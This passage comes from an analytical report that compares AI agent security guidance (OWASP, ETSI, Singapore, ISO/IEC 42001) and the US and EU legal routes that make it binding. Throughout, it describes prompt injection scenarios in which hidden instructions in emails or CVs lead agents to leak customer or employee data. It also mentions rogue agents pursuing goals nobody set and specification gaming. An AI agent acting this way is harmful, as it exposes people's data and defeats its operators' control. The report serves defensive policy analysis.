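| Agent goal hijack | A customer's email contains hidden instructions |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its email tool to send out customer records |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A thief uses the payment key |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A courier plug-in changes its description after installation |
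| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a program that came with an attachment |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about refund policy affects later cases |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An outsider forges a message from the support agent |
| Cascading failures | One wrong record leads to hundreds of wrong refunds |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | An employee approves a refund because the agent's summary sounds convincing |
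| Rogue agents | The agent keeps pursuing a goal that the shop never set |

The OWASP categories overlap. One malicious email could hijack an agent's goal, make it misuse a tool and leave a false note in its memory, so a company that counted incidents by category would need a rule for choosing among them.

OWASP asks companies that deploy agents to work out which risks on the list apply to them and add defences. It also extends least privilege to what it calls least agency, which means giving an agent no more freedom to act than its task needs. The shop, for example, could use a fixed program for routine refunds and an agent only for unusual ones.

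The list helps testers find gaps, but it is poor evidence that none remain. A tester can test a product against each of the ten risks and report the results, but OWASP issues no certificate and sets no pass mark. A seller that advertises that its agent "covers the OWASP Top 10" may have run thousands of adaptive attacks or only filled in a form, so a buyer would have to ask for the test results.

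### The European standard and the UK code behind it

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies and governments, developed the code into a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223. The code and the standard each have 13 principles, which range from designing a system to disposing of its data when a company stops using the system.

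The standard gives separate duties to developers and to "system operators", the organisations that put an AI system to use. The shop would be a system operator, so it would have to limit the agent's permissions on other systems to those its function requires, and assess the risk of those permissions. It would also have to log what the system and its users do, and prepare and test a plan for incidents.

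EN 304 223 is easier to check than most of the other documents because it marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". An assessor can go through the requirements one at a time and ask for evidence, such as the shop's list of permissions and the written reason for each.

However, the standard covers all AI systems, including programs that only classify images, and some of its requirements become vague when a company applies them to an agent. If the agent chooses its own steps, it is unclear which permissions its function requires. The shop could justify broad permissions by pointing to an unusual case that might one day need them. A future overlay for agents could help by listing typical permissions for typical jobs.

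### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary and, unlike the ETSI standard, deals specifically with agents. It asks organisations to do four things:

- assess the risks in advance and set bounds on what the agent can do;
- make particular people accountable for it;
- use technical controls and tests before and after launch;
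- give the people who use the agent the information and training they need.

In practice, the shop would choose which tools the agent gets, decide which actions need approval and name someone responsible for each part. The framework emphasizes automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right. Companies following it would therefore need to test and maintain their approval steps, whereas they could satisfy most of the other documents by adding a step and never checking it again.

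No auditor certifies compliance with the framework. Much of it concerns matters of judgement on which two honest assessors could disagree, such as whether a person's oversight is meaningful. A shop could still collect evidence about its oversight by occasionally inserting a wrong refund into the approval queue and counting how often employees caught it.

The framework also asks organisations to weigh a task's risks and restrict the agent's access and autonomy accordingly, whereas the Five Eyes agencies advise confining agents to low-risk tasks. The framework's approach is closer to how companies already use agents, but it relies on each company to judge its own risks honestly, even when doing so could rule out a profitable use.

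### A certificate for the management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only document in this group with an established certification system. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2023, before most companies used agents. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control how it develops or uses AI.

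A company that wants a certificate must set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, choose suitable controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks the evidence. The shop, for example, would need to show that it had considered how the refund agent might harm customers and acted on the result.

The auditor examines how the company manages AI, not how well a particular agent resists attack. Suppose the shop assesses the danger of hidden instructions, decides to buy a filter and records the decision properly. It could pass the audit even if adaptive attacks beat the filter nine times out of ten. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, but the following year a misconfigured test environment let its models reach real companies. The certificate makes it more likely that a company has someone responsible for such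 problems, but buyers should not read it as a test result for the product.

### The documents side by side

The finished documents deal with the main failures in different ways:

| Document | Injection | Credentials | Uninstructed actions | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Validate and filter input, and consider how trustworthy each source is | Own identity for each agent, with minimal and short-lived access | Explicit prohibitions, human approval and tests for specification gaming | Response plans and shared threat information, but no threshold for reports |
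| OWASP Top 10 | First on the list, as goal hijack | Third on the list | Tenth on the list, as rogue agents | Not its subject |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A threat to assess and test for | Only the permissions the function requires | Human oversight and monitoring | A tested incident plan and help for affected users |
| Singapore's framework | Technical controls and testing | Limits on tools and access | Bounded autonomy and approval at set points | Monitoring after launch |
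| ISO/IEC 42001 | Left to the company's risk assessment | Left to the company's risk assessment | Left to the company's risk assessment | A plan for telling users about incidents |
| October 2026 practices | Separate from control incidents | Access limited to the task | The main subject | Contact those affected, notify government and inform the public |

The documents agree most on credentials. Every document that gives specific advice recommends giving an agent as little access as its task allows, and this advice also has the best evidence behind it. The documents broadly agree on monitoring and human approval too, though the measurements supporting those are more limited.

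The documents discuss prompt injection extensively but set few firm requirements for it. None gives a maximum attack success rate, or the number and type of attacks an agent should be tested against before deployment, so a company could follow all of them and still not know whether a 1% success rate is acceptable. Requiring at least one fixed rule outside the model, as the commenters demand, would fill part of this gap. The Five Eyes guidance comes closest by recommending hard constraints that agents cannot override, but it lists them among many other safeguards and does not make them a condition for using an agent.

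The documents also differ on who should check an agent's work. The Five Eyes agencies would sometimes let a second agent do it, while Singapore's framework focuses on making human checks effective.

The advice is least developed on incident reporting. The October practices, by NIST, NSA and CISA, cover it at length, but the shop is not their main audience. If the refund agent leaked an address, the shop would find more advice in these documents on investigating the leak than on whom to tell and how soon. Data breach laws may cover notification, and the voluntary documents would be more useful if they referred readers to those laws.

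Most of this guidance is written for organisations that build or run agents, and it offers little to the customer whose address leaked. It mostly covers outsiders as people to inform after something has gone wrong. It largely omits compensation and the situation of a shop that receives requests from a customer's own agent, which the shop does not control.

### How many companies follow the guidance

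Evidence on compliance is scarce. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals about how their organisations secure AI. These organisations most often used general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, controls they had built themselves, and finally products made specifically for AI security.

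This appears to match the advice of the Five Eyes agencies and most of NIST's commenters to treat AI as part of ordinary cyber security, but it could equally mean that companies have changed nothing since they began using agents. Zeltser recommends that companies check whether their existing tools cover the different types of AI they use. The survey's respondents were interested enough in AI security to answer it, so the average company may be doing less.

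The Technology Policy Institute found that companies cited the OWASP lists, ISO/IEC 42001 and several NIST frameworks across the responses to NIST, which shows that they know these documents. But a company can cite a framework without applying it to its own agents, and those that respond to NIST are probably better informed than most.

The little that is known about practice suggests that companies do less than the guidance asks. The Five Eyes agencies want each agent to have a separate identity and credentials that expire when the job is done. The borrowed logins and four-month tokens that the OpenID Foundation reported fall well short of that, though companies may have improved since. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are the only form of compliance that outsiders could count, but a count would show how many companies manage AI in an orderly way, not how many have put a limit on an agent's payment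 key.

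## How voluntary guidance becomes binding

No regulator can fine a company for ignoring the Five Eyes guidance or the OWASP list, but the advice can become binding if a statute adopts it, a contract includes it or a court uses it to judge whether the company was careful. The Technology Policy Institute wrote in June 2026 that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect", and expected any NIST standard on agents to influence negligence suits, federal purchasing and insurance. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's work may affect how companies vet suppliers and what supervisors expect of regulated firms. Both are forecasts about agents, but older security standards have already become binding through statutes, contracts and court decisions.

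### Statutes that adopt a standard

A legislature can require companies to follow a document written by someone else, a method lawyers call incorporation by reference. Nevada did this in 2009 with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of security rules created by the card networks. A business that accepts payment cards in Nevada must comply with the current version. The private council that maintains the standard can therefore change these businesses' legal duties by revising it, without a vote in the legislature.

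The Nevada law already affects some agents. Since March 2025, PCI DSS has required companies to limit software accounts, as well as people's accounts, to the least privilege they need. Nobody wrote this rule with agents in mind, but if a Nevada shop's refund agent can reach systems that hold card data, the shop has a legal duty to restrict the agent's access.

Much of the guidance written for agents is worded too loosely to adopt as binding rules, though a legislature could easily ban agents from changing their own permissions.

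### Federal agencies and SP 800-53

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is optional for most companies but not for US federal agencies. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for complying with NIST's mandatory standards. One of those standards, FIPS 200, requires agencies to select controls from SP 800-53 according to how much harm a breach could do. National security systems follow separate rules.

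An agent on an agency's network is part of an information system, so this duty covers it. But until NIST finishes its overlays for agents, each agency has to work out for itself how the general controls apply to agents.

The government enforces FISMA internally. A senior official must authorise a system before it goes into use, the agency's inspector general reviews the security programme every year, and the White House budget office oversees the agencies. Members of the public cannot sue under the law.

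These checks can fail. In November 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employees' records, reported that 11 major systems were running without valid authorisation and recommended that the agency consider shutting them down. The agency kept them running. The following year, it disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

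### Procurement and FedRAMP

Agencies pass their security duties on to suppliers through contracts. For cloud services they use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. FedRAMP assesses a service against controls from SP 800-53, and other agencies can reuse the result. A company will generally need this authorisation to sell agencies a cloud-hosted AI agent.

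Defence contractors that hold certain sensitive information must apply SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements that NIST derived from SP 800-53. A contractor that knowingly misstates its compliance can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss, plus penalties. An employee who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

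The defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle a case over its cybersecurity compliance. In January 2021, it had reported a score of 104 for its compliance with SP 800-171, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant put the score at −142 in July 2022, but the company did not correct its report until June 2023. It had also used an outside email host without making sure that the host met the required FedRAMP security level. The company's own score was 246 points higher than the consultant's, so a buyer has good reason to ask who assessed a supplier's AI agent.

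### Private contracts and insurance

Companies can make almost any published document binding on each other by writing it into a contract. Outside Nevada, PCI DSS mostly works this way. The card networks bind the banks and payment processors, which bind the shops.

After thieves stole about 60,000 card numbers belonging to customers of the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's, Mastercard charged the chain's payment processor about $1.9 million, and the processor passed the bill on to the chain under their contract. The chain had cyber insurance, but in 2016 a federal court in Arizona held that the policy did not cover liabilities the chain had taken on by contract.

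A shop could likewise require the supplier of its refund agent to follow the OWASP list. The shop would do better to require measures it can check, such as a separate credential for each agent and access tokens that expire within an hour. A small shop may have little power to get such terms from a large supplier. The shop's customers usually cannot enforce the terms, because they are not parties to the contract.

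Insurers ask applicants about their security, and a company that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer used it only to protect its firewall, and the manufacturer agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could also ask whether a company's AI agents use employees' logins.

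Some insurers may instead decline to cover agents. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An insurer that excludes a risk has no financial reason to ask how well a company controls it.

### Reasonable care and *The T.J. Hooper*

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the harm as a result. Published guidance bears on the second point because it is evidence that people in the field knew of a precaution and thought it worth taking.

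In *Shames-Yeakel v. Citizens Financial Bank* (2009), a federal court in Illinois allowed a couple's negligence claim against their bank to proceed after a thief used their online banking login to take $26,500 from their credit line. Federal banking regulators had advised banks in 2005 that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk transactions, and the court treated that advice as evidence. The bank had been slow to add a further check.

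A company that has ignored guidance might argue that its competitors did too. A US federal appeals court dealt with that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank one barge from each tow. Radio stations had broadcast a warning, and other tugs that received it had taken shelter. The two tugs had no working radio receivers, and almost no tug company supplied receivers at the time.

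Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is often a fair measure of care but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts decide what care requires, because otherwise an industry could protect all its members from liability if they all neglected the same precaution.

Under this reasoning, a company cannot excuse an agent's use of a borrowed login by showing that many other companies do the same. Following published guidance does not settle the matter in the company's favour either, since the guidance may also have lagged behind available precautions. But companies do not have to adopt every conceivable safeguard. The radio receivers in the case were cheap, available and likely to have saved the barges. A refund limit enforced by the payment provider easily meets the same conditions.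 It would be harder to call a company careless for not using CaMeL, because CaMeL can stop an agent from completing many of its tasks.

### Companies that claim to follow a standard

A company that advertises compliance with a voluntary standard can be liable if the claim is false. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. In 2016, Henry Schein Practice Solutions paid $250,000 to settle FTC charges over its software for dentists. The company had advertised that the software's encryption met industry standards, but according to the FTC, the software used a weaker method than NIST recommended.

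A company that falsely claims to follow voluntary guidance can also deceive investors. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds, partly over a security statement on its website. The company had written that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and gave employees only the access they needed, but the SEC alleged that many employees routinely had administrator rights. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the fraud claim about the statement continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

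Deception law does not cover a company that neglects security and makes no claims about it, and it may encourage companies to make fewer claims. A buyer can respond by asking for a specific written statement before signing a contract. A statement about an agent such as "only this agent can use this key" would be far easier to prove or disprove than "we follow best practice".

### Safe harbours in Ohio and Texas

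A safe-harbour law leaves a framework voluntary but gives companies that follow it some legal protection. Ohio's 2018 law, now in the Ohio Revised Code as *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives a company a defence against lawsuits that blame a data breach on its poor security. The company must have a written security programme, comply with it, and be able to show that the programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171, FedRAMP's framework and the ISO/IEC 27000 standards. Companies have one year to adapt after a framework's final revision is published.

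The defence applies only to tort claims, which are civil claims for harm, such as negligence, so it doesn't cover breach of contract. It also requires a data breach involving unauthorised access to personal data and a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. If a refund agent pays the wrong person, the defence doesn't protect the shop, because no data has leaked.

None of the agent guidance is on Ohio's list. An agent overlay from NIST would build on SP 800-53, which is on the list, but it would probably not count as a revision of that catalogue. A company might therefore keep its defence without adopting the overlay.

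Proving conformity could be difficult. A law firm's client alert, *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, notes that many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. The company would probably have to use its own records and an expert witness to persuade a court that it had conformed, just after a breach had cast doubt on its security.

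Texas's 2025 AI law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, in the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as through testing or feedback from others. An internal review also qualifies, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. On this reading, a company that follows the profile but never finds its violation has no defence under that clause. Some summaries suggest broader protection, including one by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which describes a company as not liable if it substantially complies with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar standard.

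The Texas defence also has little to do with agent security. The law prohibits, for example, developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. It does not require companies to protect an agent from prompt injection or limit its permissions, so a company would not need the defence for failing to do so. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case for penalties, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Someone who loses money because of an insecure agent would have to sue under other law.

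A separate 2025 Texas law is closer to Ohio's. It protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a data breach if they have a suitable security programme. The requirements are lighter for smaller firms, and those with fewer than 20 employees can qualify with basic measures such as password policies and staff training. Victims can still claim compensation for their losses.

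### Presumption of conformity in the EU

EU product laws often state a broad requirement and leave the technical detail to standards. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities presume that an AI system that follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The standard remains voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

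The presumption applies only if the European Commission requested the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It covers only what the standard covers, and an authority can still challenge a product. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act's standards, so being a European standard on AI security is not enough for ETSI's EN 304 223 to qualify.

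The relevant draft is CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. It entered public enquiry in May 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments until 15 July. In mid-2026, the draft was listed for publication on 12 January 2027, and its status under the AI Act was "not harmonized". A company that follows the draft today may be preparing sensibly, but it gets no presumption of conformity with the Act.

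To speed up delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let them skip the final formal vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. This could bring a standard into use sooner, but a weakness that reviewers find during the enquiry might stay in the first edition.

The treatment of agents may be one such weakness. Nannini, Smith and colleagues report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the drafting cycle for *prEN 18282* ended before OWASP published its agent list, and that the working documents did not yet include the list's findings. They also quote the Future Society, a research organisation, which concluded that the AI Act's standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Responsibility for the draft has passed to others since their April paper, so the final text may address agents better.

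DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft. This is trivial for a large developer but may deter a customer or journalist who wants to know what the presumption of conformity is based on. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest can require the Commission to disclose them.

### Least privilege from advice to lawsuit

The same advice can have very different legal effects depending on where a company operates. Suppose a supplier sells an agent that screens job applications. The agent needs to read applications and invite people to interviews. To save time, the supplier has customers give it an administrator's key to the whole personnel database, which includes employees' bank details. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the agent emails the bank details to a stranger.

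The supplier could have prevented this by following the Five Eyes guidance to limit an agent's privileges to "the minimum required for its task". That advice can reach it in several ways:

| Where least privilege appears | Who can enforce it | What proof counts |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Nobody | None |
| Control AC-6, when a federal agency runs the agent | The agency's authorising official and its overseers | Lists of permissions, interviews with staff, tests of the agent's key |
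| Federal contract | The agency, or the Justice Department or a whistleblower if the supplier lied | The contract, the security plan, test results, internal messages |
| EU standard under the AI Act | National market surveillance authorities | Technical documentation and the conformity assessment |
| Negligence suit | Employees who suffered harm | Logs, expert evidence, the guidance itself, proof of loss |

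The guidance has no legal force of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe it as general material, not legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

AC-6 puts a similar rule into a control that an assessor can test. It limits users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which include agents, to the access they need for their assigned tasks. NIST includes AC-6 in its standard control sets for systems where a breach could do moderate or serious harm, but not in the set for low-impact systems. A database with employees' bank details would probably be in one of the higher groups. The assessor could use the recruitment agent's key to request a bank record. If the request succeeded, the agency would have to explain why the agent needed that access.

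A federal contract extends the duty to the supplier, but its exact terms matter. If the supplier promised to apply AC-6, the agency could withhold payment or end the contract after the leak. To win a False Claims Act case, the Justice Department would also have to show that the supplier knew its claim of compliance was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the claim mattered to the government's decision to pay. An internal email warning about the administrator's key would be strong evidence.

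In the EU, Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk, so the AI Act's security requirements would cover this one. They infer from the Act, rather than quote from the draft, that a cybersecurity standard for such agents would have to deal with limits on privilege outside the model. Once the Commission has published a reference to a suitable standard, the supplier could comply with it to gain the presumption of conformity. Until then, the supplier would need its own evidence that an agent with an administrator's key was secure enough, which would be hard to produce after the leak.

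In the United States, the employees could sue for negligence without showing that any standard bound the supplier. Their expert could point to the guidance and AC-6 as evidence that least privilege was a familiar precaution. If the supplier replied that other recruitment agents also used administrators' keys, the employees could cite *The T.J. Hooper*.

They could also argue from cost. In a 1947 case, Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a narrower key would have cost $5,000 to set up and cut the yearly chance of a $2 million leak from 1% to 0.1%. The expected saving would be

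(0.01 − 0.001) × $2,000,000 = $18,000 a year.

The precaution would be well worth its cost. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the comparison helps explain why leaving out a cheap safeguard is hard to justify. The employees would still have to prove that the narrower key would have stopped the leak and that they suffered a loss the law recognises. Some states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the case could fail even if the supplier had been careless.

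### The case for keeping guidance voluntary

NIST's request for advice drew arguments about whether security rules for agents should be binding. According to the Technology Policy Institute, nine industry and advocacy groups asked for voluntary guidance: CCIA, TechNet, BSA, ACT, CTIA, USTelecom, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the Information Technology Industry Council and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI). Cybersecurity Dive reports that two banking associations also wanted guidance to be "voluntary and technology-agnostic" so that banks could adapt it to their own risks.

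One of their main arguments is that technology changes faster than regulators can write rules, which CEI calls the "pace problem". The delays to NIST's agent overlay support this concern. CEI recommends regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

CTA also cites the economic benefits, with projected industry revenue of $450 billion to $650 billion a year by 2030. That projection doesn't show how much a security rule would reduce revenue. A rule that prevented a well-publicised disaster might even increase sales.

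ACT's concern for small developers is harder to dismiss, because they must spread the cost of an audit over fewer customers. But lawmakers can scale a duty to the size of a business, as the second Texas law does in protecting small firms. Ohio's law also takes account of a company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data.

The Technology Policy Institute takes ACT's concern seriously but does not think it a major problem for now, because the companies that responded to NIST work on many different parts of agent systems and no one company could dictate the guidance. It sees more risk in setting standards, even voluntary ones. If NIST chose one company's design for agent identity, every other company would have to build its products to fit it, and the chosen company would gain a lasting advantage. Several commenters are already promoting their own designs.

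### The case for mandates

The most detailed argument for stronger duties came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) describes audit logs and limits on permissions as well-established methods that companies "severely" underuse in agents. If so, more advice will achieve little, because companies already know what to do. Mallah does not measure how many companies fall short, but the OpenID Foundation's report of borrowed logins and long-lived tokens is consistent with this claim.

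Mallah expects companies to act when failure exposes them to legal liability. The institute wants authorities to make clear that existing law on negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud covers harm from agents. Two industry coalitions also raised liability for failed agent transactions, in comments that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy published. Mallah also proposes minimum security requirements for agents that the federal government buys. These would bind only suppliers that want federal business, but they could affect other customers if those suppliers sold everyone the same product.

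A rule that applied to every maker would also remove the disadvantage secure agents face when buyers cannot tell them from insecure ones. It could also protect outsiders who had no chance to choose a safer agent, such as the employees whose bank details leaked.

The argument for mandatory incident reporting is particularly strong. Mallah points out that companies have an incentive to hide failures, so voluntary reports give an incomplete picture. The proposed duty is "lightweight" and applies only above a certain scale or level of capability, which answers much of ACT's concern. A reporting duty also does not prescribe how to build an agent, so TechNet's warning about freezing today's methods hardly applies.

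The main practical objection to mandates is paper compliance, in which a company produces the required documents but leaves the risk in place. MORSECORP had a binding duty and still reported a score far above the one its consultant calculated. The Office of Personnel Management's inspectors found the problem but could not make the agency act. Mallah acknowledges a related danger, that certifying agents one at a time could give "a false sense of security" about how they behave together. He calls for assessments by people with no commercial interest in the product.

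Rules can reduce compliance that exists only on paper by requiring results that an outsider can test. For example, an inspector can attempt a $101 refund with a key that is supposed to allow refunds only up to $100, without relying on the shop's policy documents. Broader duties, such as meaningful human oversight, are harder to test, so making them legally binding now might mostly create paperwork.

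CEI and Mallah both accept that rules take time to write. CEI concludes that regulators should avoid rigid ones. Mallah wants guidelines to anticipate more capable agents, because guidelines for today's systems will be out of date by the time they take effect. A rule that limits what a credential can do would become outdated more slowly than one about a particular model or filter.

The comments are a poor measure of support for mandates. Riggs and colleagues list implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards among the roles commenters saw for government. NIST had asked for help with voluntary guidelines, so people who wanted a new law had less reason to respond. Companies that sell or use agents also had more reason to respond than people whose data those agents might leak.

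## Laws that already apply to agent security

Several laws already cover AI agents, although hardly any mention them. The EU has rules on AI, product security, personal data and defective products, which take effect on different dates. The United States has no general federal law on AI security, so companies there mostly face state laws and older federal laws on hacking and unfair business practices.

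### When the EU's AI Act requires security

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to include agents. The legal requirements for an agent therefore depend on what people use it for and which model it runs on.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make them resilient against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications, scoring loan applicants and keeping critical infrastructure safe as examples of high-risk uses. The protection must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The article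 mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, but an email that hijacks an agent fits the general wording.

This duty is not yet in force. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law signed on 8 July (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) and published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. A supplier that gives a recruitment agent an administrator's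 key today therefore does not breach Article 15.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues put customer service agents under the Act's transparency rules, unless the agents take part in decisions about credit or insurance. Since 2 August 2026, customers have had to be able to tell that such an agent is AI, but the Act sets no security standard for it. If the shop also had the agent decide which customers could pay in instalments, the agent might be assessing their creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. A company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the supplier's duties, so the shop could become responsible for meeting Article 15.

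### Why an instruction is not a security control

Nannini and colleagues argue that a supplier cannot meet the security duty by telling the model what not to do. They describe an instruction such as "do not delete files" as "a natural language suggestion" that the model may ignore. On their reading, the software that connects the model to its tools must leave out the forbidden function. For example, an agent that summarises email should have a connection that can read messages but not send or delete them.

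They add that an agent must not do anything for a user that the user has no right to do, and that the supplier must restrict open-ended powers, such as running any program the model writes.

No court has to accept this interpretation of the Act. Nannini and colleagues place the security duty in paragraph 4 of Article 15, which deals with errors and faults, but it is in paragraph 5. A supplier could argue from the word "appropriate" in that paragraph that an instruction and a filter were enough for a minor task. The argument would be much weaker for a database of bank details, because adaptive attacks have beaten most defences that rely on a model's judgement.

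Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on sale if its behaviour drifts over time and its supplier cannot trace the changes. They wrote this in April, when they considered the Act's requirements already binding. Suppliers now have until December 2027 or later to solve the problem, because the requirements have been postponed.

### Duties on the most capable models

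A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carry this risk, and the Commission can designate others. Under the Act, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it falls into this category.

Developers of these models have had four further duties since 2 August 2025, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

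- test the model, including with simulated attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The last duty requires the developer to protect the model itself, for instance from theft, but not the payment key that a shop gives its agent. Testing with simulated attacks may reveal weaknesses to prompt injection, but Article 55 requires the developer to act on them only if they contribute to a systemic risk, and a series of wrongful $100 refunds would almost certainly not be one.

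How far Article 55 applies before a model's release is also debatable. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. At least one model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so its developer could argue that the duties did not yet cover it.

### Reporting flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of its duties, including secure design, start on 11 December 2027. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that they also cover products already on sale.

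The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. According to TechTarget, reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a national response team, and severe incidents include those that compromise sensitive data.

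Whether an agent's maker has these duties may depend on how it delivers the agent. An agent that the shop installs on its own computers is likely to be covered, but Nannini and colleagues think one offered only as a web service may fall outside the law. A company that offers both versions could then have to report a flaw in the installed one but not in the online one.

It is less clear when a prompt injection reveals a reportable vulnerability, because every language model is open to injection to some degree. A specific way to attack a product through injection is easier to classify as a vulnerability. For example, Microsoft issued a security advisory for the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot.

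The CRA covers security, so it does little about an agent that causes harm without an attacker. Nannini and colleagues find that EU law has no general safety requirement for stand-alone agents outside the high-risk category. The Australian assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym booking would probably fall into this gap if it were sold in the EU.

### Security duties for personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers the refund agent if the shop sells to people in the EU, because the agent handles their names and addresses. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. The duty falls on the shop, which decides how to use the data, and on any supplier that handles the data for it.

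Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, it confirms that an agent's autonomy does not relieve the organisation that deploys it of responsibility. The authority also adopted a rule of thumb that an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight:

- process untrusted input;
- access sensitive data;
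- take autonomous action that affects people.

The refund agent arguably does all three. The shop could comply by having an employee approve any outgoing email that contains a customer's details. The guidance is not law, but a regulator could cite it when judging whether the shop's security was appropriate.

In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a data breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation responsible for the data must prove that its measures were appropriate. The shop's records are therefore important. A shop whose only protection was a line in the agent's instructions would have to prove that this was appropriate.

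### Compensation for defective software

Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the EU market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care, and an attacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Nannini and colleagues regard a breach of Article 15 of the AI Act as strong evidence of a defect.

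The directive covers only some kinds of damage. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. Someone whose personal assistant deleted their family photographs could have a claim. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves, so a claim over a leaked address or a mistaken payment would need another legal basis. The client would also need one in an example from Nannini and colleagues, in which a financial agent relies on stale data and costs a client money.

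### California's SB 53 and its gap

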